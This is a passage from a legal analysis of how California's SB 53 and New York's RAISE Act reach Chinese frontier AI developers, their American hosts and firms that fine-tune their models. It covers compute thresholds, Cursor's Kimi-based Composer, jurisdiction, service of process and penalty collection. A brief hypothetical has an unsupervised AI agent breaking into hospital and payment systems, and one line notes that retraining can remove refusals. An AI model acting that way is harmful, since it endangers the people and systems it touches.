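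Running a Chinese model on an American server helps keep American data out of China, but it doesn't help with the risks covered by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon can do so from an American server. In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model, but she is responding to the fear about data. For the risks in the two laws, it matters both what went into the training, which the developer knows, and what people are doing with the model, which the host knows. The laws put duties only on the developer.

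Besides hosting models, Fireworks lets customers run reinforcement learning on a model, according to Moonshot's statement. Neither law defines "trained," which leaves open who has trained a model when one company owns the computers and another decides how to use them. The natural answer is the customer, who chooses the data and the goals and keeps the result. Otherwise a cloud company could become a frontier developer without knowing what its customers were training.

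#### Hosts that train frontier models of their own

Unlike Fireworks, Google is almost certainly a frontier developer already, because of its Gemini models. Both laws require "a frontier developer" to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and neither says that the developer must have trained the model itself. If Google Cloud offers the Hangzhou model to customers, it makes a frontier model available to third parties. Read literally, both laws then require Google to publish a report on it.

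A court would probably not go that far. A large developer has to add summaries of the risk assessments required by its framework, and the framework covers "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which naturally means its own. The duty to report incidents is likewise limited to a developer's own models. But one could argue the opposite from the same text, because the legislature wrote "its" when it meant a developer's own models and left the word out here. A host could also write the basic report easily, as it needs little more than a website, a release date and a list of languages. Google could remove the doubt by copying those details from the Chinese developer's model card onto its own site.

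Oddly, under this reading Google would have to produce a report for the Hangzhou model, but a start-up that served the same model to the same customers would not.

#### New York's penalty on "any person"

One passage in the RAISE Act might reach an ordinary host. Section 1428(5) lets the state office fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current disclosure on file. A host is a person that operates models, but the act never defines "large frontier model".

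If the San Francisco company has machines in Albany and the Hangzhou developer has filed nothing, the office could argue that no one may operate a large developer's model in New York until that developer has registered. The fine is $1,000 a day, plus the developer's unpaid share of the office's costs. The office imposes the fine after its own hearing, so it wouldn't first have to sue anyone in China.

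The text doesn't support this result well, though it would be convenient for the state. The penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The amount depends on how many days "the entity fails to file", which makes no sense for a host that has no duty to file. A host also couldn't complete the form, which requires naming the developer's owners over the past five years. The phrase "large frontier model" seems to be a drafting error for a large developer's frontier model, and courts are reluctant to impose fines based on such errors.

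The office could try to settle the matter under section 1429, which allows it to make rules to implement the act and to consider further reporting requirements. A rule explaining the undefined term would be an ordinary use of that power, but a rule that put a new duty on every host would invite a lawsuit, because an agency can't extend a statute to people the legislature left out. Until the office or a court rules, a cautious host with machines in New York might check whether the developers of its largest models appear on the list of filers that the office must publish.

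### American companies that modify the weights

The Texas firm does train something, so the amount of training matters. Under both laws, the test is whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the plain reading, only the firm's own operations count. The alternative is to also count the operations used to train the model it started from.

| Operations in the Chinese model | Operations the American firm adds | Total | Frontier developer if only its own operations count? | Frontier developer if it inherits the rest? |
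|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

The first row is roughly what happens if a firm retrains a model of K3's size on a budget of a few million dollars. The total is nowhere near the threshold, so there is no frontier model and nothing to argue about. In the third row the firm passes on its own operations alone. (A firm that added exactly 10^26 would not, because a model has to exceed the threshold.)

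In the second row, the Chinese company used a fifth of the 10^26 threshold and the American firm used nine-tenths, so the total is high enough to make the result a frontier model. If only a firm's own operations count, neither company is a frontier developer, and neither has any obligations. With a base model of 2 × 10^25 operations, this happens whenever the American firm adds between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26.

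The fourth row shows the Texas firm, which added less than one percent to the compute used to train the Hangzhou model. If the original training compute counts toward the firm's total, the firm becomes a frontier developer. A graduate student who fine-tunes the same weights over a weekend would become one too, and she would have to publish a transparency report if she put the result online.

#### Which reading is better

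*More on SB 53*, a commentary from before the bill passed, argues that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations, since the definition depends on the computing power used by the person, "not someone else". In a comment below it, a reader objected that the compute count includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, and asked why the original run wouldn't count for someone who fine-tunes the model.

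Under the definition of a frontier model, the computing power used in the original training run counts toward the model's total. Whether a company that modifies the model is a frontier developer depends on a separate definition, which also refers to the computing power that the person has used. That wording would be pointless if everyone who worked on a frontier model were treated as having used all the computing power that went into it.

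A regulator could answer that the second definition refers back to the technical specifications in the first, that these include the original run, and that a firm that builds on a model has, in a sense, used the computing that produced it. This stretches the meaning of "used" a long way and would greatly increase the number of developers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that developers can derive models from one base that differ from each other by only a little fine-tuning, and that it may often be impractical for a regulator to deal with each one separately.

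The better reading therefore counts only a firm's own operations, though this makes the threshold easy to avoid. Suppose a Chinese group has one subsidiary train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a second subsidiary add another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary has exceeded the threshold of 10^26. The rule on affiliates doesn't help, because it combines their revenue and not their computing. New York's law covers this case because it defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, and two subsidiaries following one plan are such a group. SB 53's AI chapter has no such definition, so California would have to argue that the parent company trained the model because it planned both runs.

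Other lawmakers have dealt with modified models directly:

- A federal export rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration soon dropped, exempted models built on published weights if the additional training stayed within a limit. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the limit was 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The additions of 10^24 in the table would have been exempt, and the larger ones would not.
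- Colorado's 2024 AI law put developers' duties on anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system, as MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains. It had no compute threshold.

California and New York could have chosen either approach. As the laws are written, an American company can use almost 10^26 operations on a Chinese model before it has any obligations under either law.

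#### Whether the original developer answers for the changes

*More on SB 53* also notes that the law requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model without specifying who modified it. The original developer might therefore have to publish a new report whenever someone else changes its model's weights, even if that person is anonymous.

This worry seems exaggerated. The report is due when a frontier developer deploys the modified version. The Hangzhou developer is a frontier developer, but the Texas firm, which deploys the modified version, is not. More likely, the modified version will have no report at all. That could matter for safety, since retraining can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

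### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-documented American product built on a Chinese model is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, a maker of programming software. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its engineers compared several open models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. They trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real sessions with Cursor's product.

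Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched the model. Its use of Kimi became public after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), and one of Cursor's founders later called the omission a miss. A transparency report would not have prevented the omission, because none of the seven required items is the name of the model that a developer started from.

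The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, as saying that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor says its own work accounted for 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, which uses the same base.

These shares become operations once there is a figure for K2.5. Suppose Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Then:

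6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 5.8 × 10^24

| Model | From Kimi K2.5 | Added by Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Both models are below the threshold on either reading. Moonshot would have had to train K2.5 on about 78 trillion tokens for Composer 2.5 to reach 10^26 operations in total, and on about 92 trillion for Cursor's own share to reach it. Cursor therefore probably has no duties under the laws for Composer, but it has put several times as much computing into the model as Moonshot did. A company that started with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations and also contributed 85 percent of the total would use 1.1 × 10^26 itself and become a frontier developer on any reading.

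Cursor might have a second defence, though not a very strong one. It could argue that Composer isn't a foundation model because it isn't "designed for generality of output". Cursor's report describes a model specialized entirely on coding. Cursor also called Grok 4.5, which it helped to train, the first model it had built for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). But Composer starts from a general model, and the report lists answering questions, writing plans and searching the web among the things it does. Programming also covers a very wide range of tasks.

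Since building Composer, Cursor has gained an affiliate that trains frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had acquired Cursor. That alone doesn't make Cursor a frontier developer, because affiliates count only toward revenue. Helping to train Grok 4.5 might make it one, if the model exceeds the threshold and a court treats both companies as having trained it. Cursor would then be in the same position as Google. If it later released a Kimi-based model with more than 10^26 operations in total, it might owe a report even if its own share was below that, because it would be a frontier developer deploying a new frontier model.

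Cursor may need Chinese weights less in future, because it is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the total is about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, and the companies that owe the reports will both be American.

### An incident on an American host

Suppose a customer of the San Francisco company runs the Hangzhou model as an agent without supervision. The model breaks into a hospital network and a payments system, causing $2 billion in damage. This is a critical safety incident under both laws. The San Francisco company finds a record of the whole attack in its logs the next morning.

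The host doesn't have to report the attack under either law. The Hangzhou developer does, but only after it learns of the incident, which may be from the news. If the two companies have a contract, it could require the host to tell the developer about incidents, so the deadlines would start sooner. A host that just downloaded the weights has no such contract. If the customer had used the Texas firm's retrained copy instead, the developer could also dispute that the incident involved one of "its" models.

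The San Francisco company may still report the attack voluntarily. Both states must provide a way for the public to report incidents, and a host can use it. The state offices must review reports from frontier developers, but reviewing other reports is optional.

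## Suing a developer in China and collecting a penalty

A state attorney general could probably win a case against a Chinese developer that clearly broke either law, but collecting the penalty could be harder. Alibaba would most likely come to court and pay because it has so much business in the United States. DeepSeek and Moonshot could stay out of court, and the state might be unable to collect the judgment.

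Suppose the Hangzhou developer with $1 billion in revenue and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations releases the model in California and New York in January 2027, sells subscriptions there all year, and never publishes or files anything.

### What the state could ask for

California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both apply only to large frontier developers, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

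The developer would have to produce a framework, a transparency report and summaries of its internal risk assessments. National Law Review reports that New York's guidance makes each summary due 30 days after the quarter ends, so three would be due in 2027. The table also counts three for California, which is an assumption.

| Failure during 2027 | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|
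| No frontier AI framework | $1 million | $1 million |
| No transparency report | $1 million | $3 million |
| Three missing summaries | $3 million | $9 million |
| No disclosure statement for 365 days | None | $365,000 |
| Total | $5 million | about $13.4 million |

The New York total could be too high. A developer sued for the first time could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a court's finding of an earlier one. If the court agreed, the total would fall to about $5.4 million. The developer could also argue that it had nothing to summarize because it never assessed the risks of internal use, but admitting that to a judge could hurt its case.

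The full $13.4 million is only about five days' revenue for the Hangzhou developer. Alibaba took in that much roughly every 50 minutes in the first nine months of 2025. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would turn New York's two maximum penalties into daily amounts, so a single repeat violation could cost $90 million in a month.

### New York's register of large developers

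New York can impose one penalty without suing. Under section 1428, the state's AI office can levy $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement after holding its own hearing. New York's attorney general might also treat the missing statement as another document the developer failed to transmit, which would add a penalty of up to $3 million.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must register through the office's portal. A spokeswoman said the state could act against companies that don't register, but didn't say how.

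The office's published list of filers may be incomplete until the deadline of 1 January 2027. A Chinese developer's absence from it would prove little, because the company might be below the thresholds or ignoring the law. A filing would be much more useful to the state, because the company would all but concede that it has a frontier model, revenue above $500 million and a connection to New York, which are the facts that outsiders find hardest to prove.

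Filing wouldn't make the company much easier to sue in other ways, because the statute doesn't require it to appoint an agent to receive lawsuits or to accept the jurisdiction of New York's courts. The office decides the statement's form and contents, so it could ask for an agent's name, but a company that meant to ignore the law would not give one.

The attorney general's AI unit is also new. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Letitia James has picked Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and is still hiring. A small team may well prefer to start with defendants it can reach.

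### Whether the court has power over the company

Even if a company broke a state's law, the Constitution lets the state's courts bind it only if it has certain "minimum contacts" with the state. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this test in *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945).

A state's courts can have jurisdiction over a company in two ways. They can hear any claim against a company that is at home in the state, which usually means it is headquartered or incorporated there. No Chinese developer is at home in New York or California, and a listing on the New York Stock Exchange doesn't change that. Otherwise, the company must have deliberately directed its business at the state, the claim must arise from or relate to that business, and it must be reasonable to make the company defend itself there.

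Each state also has a long-arm statute, which defines when its courts may use this power over defendants from outside the state. California's statute allows it whenever the Constitution does, while New York's is narrower. The provision most useful to New York's attorney general covers a company that transacts business in the state, or contracts anywhere to supply goods or services there, if the claim arises from that business or contract.

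#### Subscriptions and free apps

The case is easiest to make against a developer that sells paid subscriptions. In *American Girl v. Zembrka* (2024), a federal appeals court held that New York's statute covered a website in China that had taken orders and PayPal payments for dolls from a buyer in New York, even though the seller had cancelled the orders and refunded the money. A developer that charges New Yorkers every month for a model does far more business there, and the missing report concerns the product it sells them.

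A free app collects data even though users pay nothing. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian used his phone to buy clothes from an online shop. Shopify, a Canadian company that processed the payment, installed tracking software on the phone and used it to build a profile of him. Shopify argued that it hadn't aimed at California in particular because it treated customers everywhere the same way. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument by ten votes to one. It held that a company can aim at California even if it does the same thing in every other state, and noted that Shopify knew where the phone was.

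The reasoning in *Briskin* closely fits a Chinese chat app, since the app also runs on phones in California and collects data from them. But *Briskin* doesn't bind California's own courts, where the attorney general would probably sue. A private company usually couldn't move the case to federal court, because the rule that lets outsiders do so covers suits between citizens of different states or countries, and a state isn't a citizen. California's courts would probably still allow a suit over the app. In *Snowney v. Harrah's Entertainment* (2005), the state's highest court allowed a suit against Nevada hotels that had advertised to Californians and taken their bookings online.

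#### Free downloads

A developer that only publishes weights has a much better defence. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), the film industry sued a student in Indiana in a California court because he had posted code online for getting around the copy protection on DVDs. California's highest court held, four to three, that knowing the code might hurt companies in the state wasn't enough to give its courts jurisdiction over him. He had put the code on a website that anyone could read, and he had no other dealings with California.

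A developer could argue that it did the same thing with a much larger file. The state would answer that the student had nothing to sell, whereas a company publishes weights to win customers for its paid service. The state would also look for related contracts. Moonshot's commercial agreement with California-based Fireworks AI is one such contact, and a deal with Google to share the income from hosting K3 would be another. The state would still have to connect the contract to the missing report, which is easier if both concern the same model.

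| How the model reaches people in the state | The state's case for power over the developer |
|---|---|
| Paid subscription or API | Strong |
| Free app that collects data from users' phones | Fairly strong, especially in California |
| Weights on Hugging Face, with a hosting contract in the state | Plausible |
| Weights on Hugging Face and nothing else | Weak |
| A copy that someone else uploaded | Very weak |

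The statutes can therefore cover a developer that the courts can't reach. A Chinese company that publishes a frontier model's weights and sells nothing in the United States probably owes New York a transparency report, but could quite possibly get a lawsuit over the report dismissed.

### Delivering the papers in China

The state must formally notify the company of the lawsuit, a step called service. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty that requires each member to have a central authority to receive and deliver foreign court papers. The state would send the complaint, with a Chinese translation, to China's central authority, which is in the Ministry of Justice.

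Serving papers in China commonly takes many months and can take more than a year. The Hague Service Convention also lets a government refuse a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security. The convention covers only "civil or commercial matters". American lawyers would call a suit to collect a penalty civil because nobody faces a criminal charge, but China's Ministry of Justice could return the papers on the ground that a fine owed to a government is neither civil nor commercial.

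Delay alone wouldn't stop the case. Under Article 15 of the convention, a court may enter judgment without proof of delivery if at least six months have passed since the papers were sent and the state has made every reasonable effort to get a certificate from the central authority. If the attorney general sent the papers in January 2028, she could in principle ask for judgment that summer.

She couldn't save time by mailing the papers, because China has objected to service by mail. Whether she could email them is disputed. Mondaq's *从美国密苏里州诉中国案看国家财产执行豁免与中企风险防范*, a guide for Chinese companies, argues that email is just a substitute for mail, so China's objection covers it too. A federal judge in Manhattan ruled against serving defendants in China by email in *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022), although other American judges have allowed it.

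A company can agree in advance to accept legal papers without the treaty's procedures. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed by contract to accept notices by courier and email. California's highest court held that the treaty therefore didn't apply, and a $414 million award against the company stood. An attorney general suing DeepSeek would have no such contract to rely on.

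#### Using an American subsidiary

Alibaba would probably receive the papers much sooner. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), a man sued the German carmaker Volkswagen over his parents' deaths in a car crash and served its American subsidiary. Illinois law treated the subsidiary as Volkswagen's agent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that service was complete in Illinois, so no papers had to go abroad and the convention didn't apply.

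Whether a Chinese developer can be served through an American affiliate depends on each state's rules about agents. California's are generous. In *Yamaha Motor v. Superior Court* (2009), an appeals court let a plaintiff serve a Japanese manufacturer through the American distributor it owned. New York's courts usually require that the parent control the subsidiary so closely that it is really a department of the parent. The attorney general would also have to check which company trained the model, because an agent for Alibaba's parent company isn't automatically an agent for a subsidiary in Hangzhou.

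### Proving the case with records held in China

To win a contested case, the state must prove that the developer used more than 10^26 operations. The best evidence would be the developer's training logs, which are probably stored in China.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the government's approval. The authorities can fine violators up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend their business. Approval seems unlikely here because training logs record how many chips of each kind a company has. Neither the company nor Beijing would want an American prosecutor to know that, especially if some of the chips had gotten around export controls.

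The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987) that an American judge may order a foreign party to produce evidence even if its own country's law forbids it. The judge first weighs factors such as how important the documents are and whether the information is available elsewhere. A federal judge in Chicago applied this test to China's Data Security Law in *Philips Medical Systems v. Buan* (2022) and ordered the defendants to produce their documents.

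If the Hangzhou developer appeared in court but refused to produce its logs, the judge could assume that the logs would have shown more than 10^26 operations. That would hurt a company like Alibaba, which has reasons to defend itself properly, but it would have no effect on a company that never appeared.

But the state needs much less evidence against a company that never responds to the suit. In California, a defendant that doesn't answer generally admits the facts in the complaint. New York requires some proof, usually a sworn statement, which an expert could base on the published parameter count and an estimate of the training tokens. The attorney general would still need an honest basis for the claim. The available estimates for V4-Pro don't provide one, and those for K3 probably don't either.

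She might get better evidence from someone who has worked for the developer. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes a September 2026 alert in which her office urged workers at AI companies to report dangerous and possibly illegal activity. An engineer who had left the Hangzhou developer for a job in California could know the size of the training run and might report it, though Chinese law could make that risky for anyone who has family in China or plans to return. Revenue would be easier to prove, since Apple, Google and the payment companies keep records in the United States.

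Another advantage of staying out of court is that the company can usually still argue later that the court had no jurisdiction over it or that the state never served it properly, though it gives up its defence on the facts. The attorney general therefore has to establish jurisdiction and serve the company properly even if nobody is there to object.

### Finding money to collect

California and New York would have little chance of collecting a penalty through Chinese courts. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penal judgments, which punish a wrong against the public instead of compensating a victim, and a civil penalty owed to the State of California falls into that category. Chinese courts do sometimes enforce ordinary American judgments. A court in Wuhan first did so in 2017, when it recognized a Los Angeles judgment in a dispute over the sale of shares.

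The same rule can make it hard to collect a penalty inside the United States. States must normally enforce each other's judgments, but the Supreme Court has never required this for penal ones. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), Nevada's highest court refused to enforce a California judgment that imposed penalties for an illegal billboard. A state is therefore safest collecting from property within its own borders. If the developer's only American property were a bank account in Texas, a New York judgment might not be enough to take it.

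A state can't collect a penalty from bank accounts in China, even if the bank has a branch in Manhattan. New York's highest court held in *Motorola Credit v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014) that an order served on a bank's New York branch doesn't freeze accounts at its branches abroad.

That leaves the money that American companies owe the developer. Apple, for example, collects subscription payments through its app store and passes them on after taking a commission. Apple and Google are both headquartered in California, so a court there could order them to pay the state instead. If Apple owed the Hangzhou developer $2 million a month, California could collect a $5 million penalty in about two and a half months. But the developer would expect this and could move its customers to another way of paying. The state might then get only the money Apple had already collected and not yet passed on.

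#### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Alibaba's shares have traded in New York since 2014. The listing gives it a strong reason not to defy an American court, though the state couldn't seize the shares, because they belong to investors. Alibaba also has American subsidiaries and offices, and its cloud business has data centers in California and Virginia. In 2024 it agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle a shareholders' lawsuit in Manhattan, more than thirty times the New York total in the table. Alibaba is therefore unlikely to risk its American business over $13 million.

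If Alibaba refused to pay, the property the state could take would depend on which company it had sued. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, but neither law makes affiliates liable for a developer's penalties. A judgment against a subsidiary in Hangzhou would let the state take that subsidiary's property, but not servers in California that belong to a different subsidiary, unless a court found that the companies weren't really separate.

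DeepSeek is not known to have an office or subsidiary in the United States. Its app is in the American app stores but has been free, so Apple may owe it nothing. DeepSeek has accepted PayPal for API credit. PayPal is based in California, but its Singapore business holds many Chinese merchants' accounts, possibly including DeepSeek's.

Moonshot is not known to have an American office either, and a company in Singapore has run its international service. That could also make a penalty harder to collect, because American customers might owe their money to the Singapore company rather than to the Beijing company that trained the model. The hosting deals Moonshot has discussed with Google, Microsoft and Amazon would matter more, because they would give it regular income from three companies that obey American court orders.

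ByteDance is the easiest of the private companies to collect from. It has subsidiaries in California, and it kept just under 20 percent of TikTok's American business when other investors took control in January 2026. If its reported 10-trillion-parameter model passes the compute threshold, the state would have valuable assets from which to collect any penalty.

A judgment against DeepSeek or Moonshot might become easier to collect over time. New York judgments last 20 years, and California's last 10 and are renewable. A developer that ignored a penalty in 2028 might want to open an American office in 2032.

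### Missouri's judgment against China

Missouri has tried something similar on a much larger scale. In April 2020, it sued the Chinese government, the Chinese Communist Party and seven other public bodies over the coronavirus pandemic. It won a judgment of about $24.5 billion in March 2025, but there is no sign that it has collected any of the money.

The state's first obstacle was jurisdiction. Foreign governments are normally immune from American lawsuits, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2022. In 2024 an appeals court revived one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because buying and selling goods is a commercial activity, which this immunity doesn't cover. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba couldn't claim the immunity because they are private companies.

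The defendants stayed away from the trial in January 2025, so nobody contested Missouri's evidence. According to Mondaq, the judge relied on the state's expert report, which counted the extra cost of equipment and lost tax revenue to 2051. The total was $8.16 billion, which the judge tripled under antitrust law.

Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, spoke of seizing Chinese-owned farmland. Chinese interests owned about 44,000 acres in the state, according to The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay* (2025). But Duncan Levin, a former prosecutor, was skeptical and told The Independent that it wasn't clear whether the defendants themselves, rather than Chinese people and companies, owned anything in Missouri.

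According to a guide on Mondaq, American courts treat a state-owned company as separate from its government and from other state-owned companies, so Missouri can't collect the Chinese government's debt from them. The guide advises Chinese companies to keep board resolutions, accounts and contracts that prove their independence. A developer that wanted to protect an American subsidiary from penalties against the parent company would keep much the same records.

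Serving the defendants was still a problem after the judgment. Legal Newsline's *Missouri seeks enforcement of $24B China COVID judgment* reports that Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, asked the court to send the judgment to six of the defendants through the State Department because earlier attempts by other routes had failed. Missouri must complete this step before it can seize anything. Mondaq notes that her request leaves out three defendants, including the Communist Party, to which the state had sent papers by email, and argues that the omission amounts to admitting the earlier service was defective.

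After years of official silence, Hubei province has since hired the American law firm White & Case to challenge the judgment, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling* (2026). In November 2026 a court in Wuhan also held a hearing in a case against Missouri and three of its current or former attorneys general. The city government and two research bodies are demanding about 356 billion yuan ($53 billion) for damage to their reputations. As of that month China was still trying to overturn the American judgment, according to NewsBreak's *Wuhan court begins hearing pandemic lawsuit against US state*. The News International's *Chinese court hears $53.5 billion COVID defamation suit* reports that legal experts see the Wuhan case as a way to make it harder for Missouri to collect.

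A case against a private developer would be simpler than Missouri's. The state wouldn't need the State Department to deliver any papers, and the company's commercial property would have no special protection. But the state would be trying to collect a penalty, which other courts are less willing to enforce than the damages Missouri won. And if a Chinese court would hear a case like the one in Wuhan, a developer fined in California might try suing the state's attorney general in China.

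### Orders against app stores, hosts and payment companies

If a state can't collect a penalty, it might prefer to cut the developer off from its American customers, but neither act gives the attorney general a way to do that. AGORA's copy of SB 53 provides for injunctions only for employees who suffer retaliation. The New York State Senate text doesn't provide for injunctions, and it enforces its ban on operating without a disclosure statement through fines.

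The attorney general could seek an injunction against the developer under California's Unfair Competition Law or New York's Executive Law. States have mostly relied on general consumer protection laws in their cases against AI companies, according to the Legal 500's article. The injunction would require a company in Hangzhou to publish a report or stop offering its model in the state. If the company ignored it, the court could fine it for contempt, but the state would then have to collect that fine too.

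It would be much harder to bind Apple, Hugging Face or PayPal with a court order. They haven't broken either law, because they didn't train the model, and an injunction normally binds only the defendant and those who help it to disobey. *Hassell v. Bird* (2018) would likely limit what a California court could order. A lawyer had won a default judgment against a woman over reviews on Yelp, including an order for Yelp to remove them. The state's highest court held that the lawyer couldn't enforce that order. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the fourth stressed that Yelp had never been a party to the case. An app store would make both arguments, though the federal law is less certain to cover an app or a file of model weights than a review.

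The state's best target would be a host that runs the model under a contract with the developer. If a court ordered the developer to stop deploying the model in California, and a host there kept serving it on the developer's behalf after learning of the order, the state could argue that the host was helping the developer violate the order. A host that only downloaded the weights isn't acting for the developer, so the order probably wouldn't cover it.

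A state could pass a new law that covers app stores directly, but it would have trouble defending that law in court. Montana passed a law in 2023 that would have fined TikTok, and any app store that offered it, $10,000 a day. A federal judge blocked it before it took effect. Congress then passed a law against app stores and hosts that carried TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the federal law in January 2025, largely on national security grounds that a state would find hard to claim.

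An official could also ask Apple or PayPal to drop the developer. Similar requests led to a lawsuit against a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which runs the RAISE Act's register. The National Rifle Association accused her of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views, and in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed. The Court said regulators may try to persuade companies but may not use threats to punish or suppress speech. A letter asking PayPal to stop serving an unregistered developer would probably be lawful if it was limited to the missing paperwork and didn't hint at action against PayPal.

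## How Chinese developers have answered foreign regulators

DeepSeek cooperated with foreign regulators when they wanted warnings, translations or small changes to its software, but refused when a regulator objected to its sending users' data to China. In January 2025 it told one Italian agency that European law didn't apply to it, and eight months later its lawyers in Milan were negotiating with another.

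This is mildly encouraging for California and New York, whose AI laws mostly require developers to produce documents. But the regulators in these cases were enforcing privacy and consumer law, and some could order a company to stop handling residents' data. Neither state's AI law gives its attorney general a similar power.

### Italy's privacy order

On 28 January 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek launched its app worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the company's offices in Hangzhou and Beijing. The Garante's press release that day, *IA* (2025), lists some of them: what personal data DeepSeek collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data on servers in China.

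DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, didn't apply to it. On 30 January officials found that the app was gone from both stores, but the website still worked for anyone who already had an account. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there, so the authority concluded that it covered DeepSeek.

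The authority issued its order the same day. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) finds that DeepSeek had failed to answer the main questions, published its privacy policy only in English, stored Italians' data in China without the required safeguards, and failed to appoint a representative in the EU. The order requires the two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as they receive it, and sets no end date. A company that ignores such an order risks criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

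The Garante said in its English press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it "blocks DeepSeek", but the order didn't technically block access. It was addressed only to DeepSeek and didn't require Apple, Google or Italian internet providers to do anything. DeepSeek had taken the app down before the order, apparently in response to the Garante's questions. The website was still available in December 2025, when officials from another Italian agency sent the chatbot a greeting and recorded its reply.

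### South Korea's investigation

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January 2025. This time the company didn't dispute that the law applied. It appointed a local agent on 10 February and stopped new downloads of its app on 15 February. People who had already installed the app could keep using it.

The commission recommended suspending the downloads and DeepSeek agreed, so two differing reports of who stopped them are both roughly right. GDN Online reports that the commission suspended them, while ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* quotes a Korean official as saying that DeepSeek did so voluntarily, after acknowledging that it had "insufficiently considered" the country's data protection laws.

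The commission announced its findings on 24 April. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February without asking for consent. It sent what users typed into the chatbot to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance.

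Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek said Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve its service and security. The commission answered that this didn't require sending users' entire prompts. DeepSeek had already stopped sending the prompts on 10 April.

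The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that DeepSeek had to publish a privacy policy in Korean, designate a representative in the country and undergo follow-up audits. IAPP calls this a corrective order, while news reports call it a recommendation. Under Korean law, such a recommendation has the force of an order once the company accepts it.

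DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy in Korean on 28 April and restored downloads of its app, a little over ten weeks after withdrawing it. It had not accepted everything the commission asked for, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

#### Why the outcomes differed

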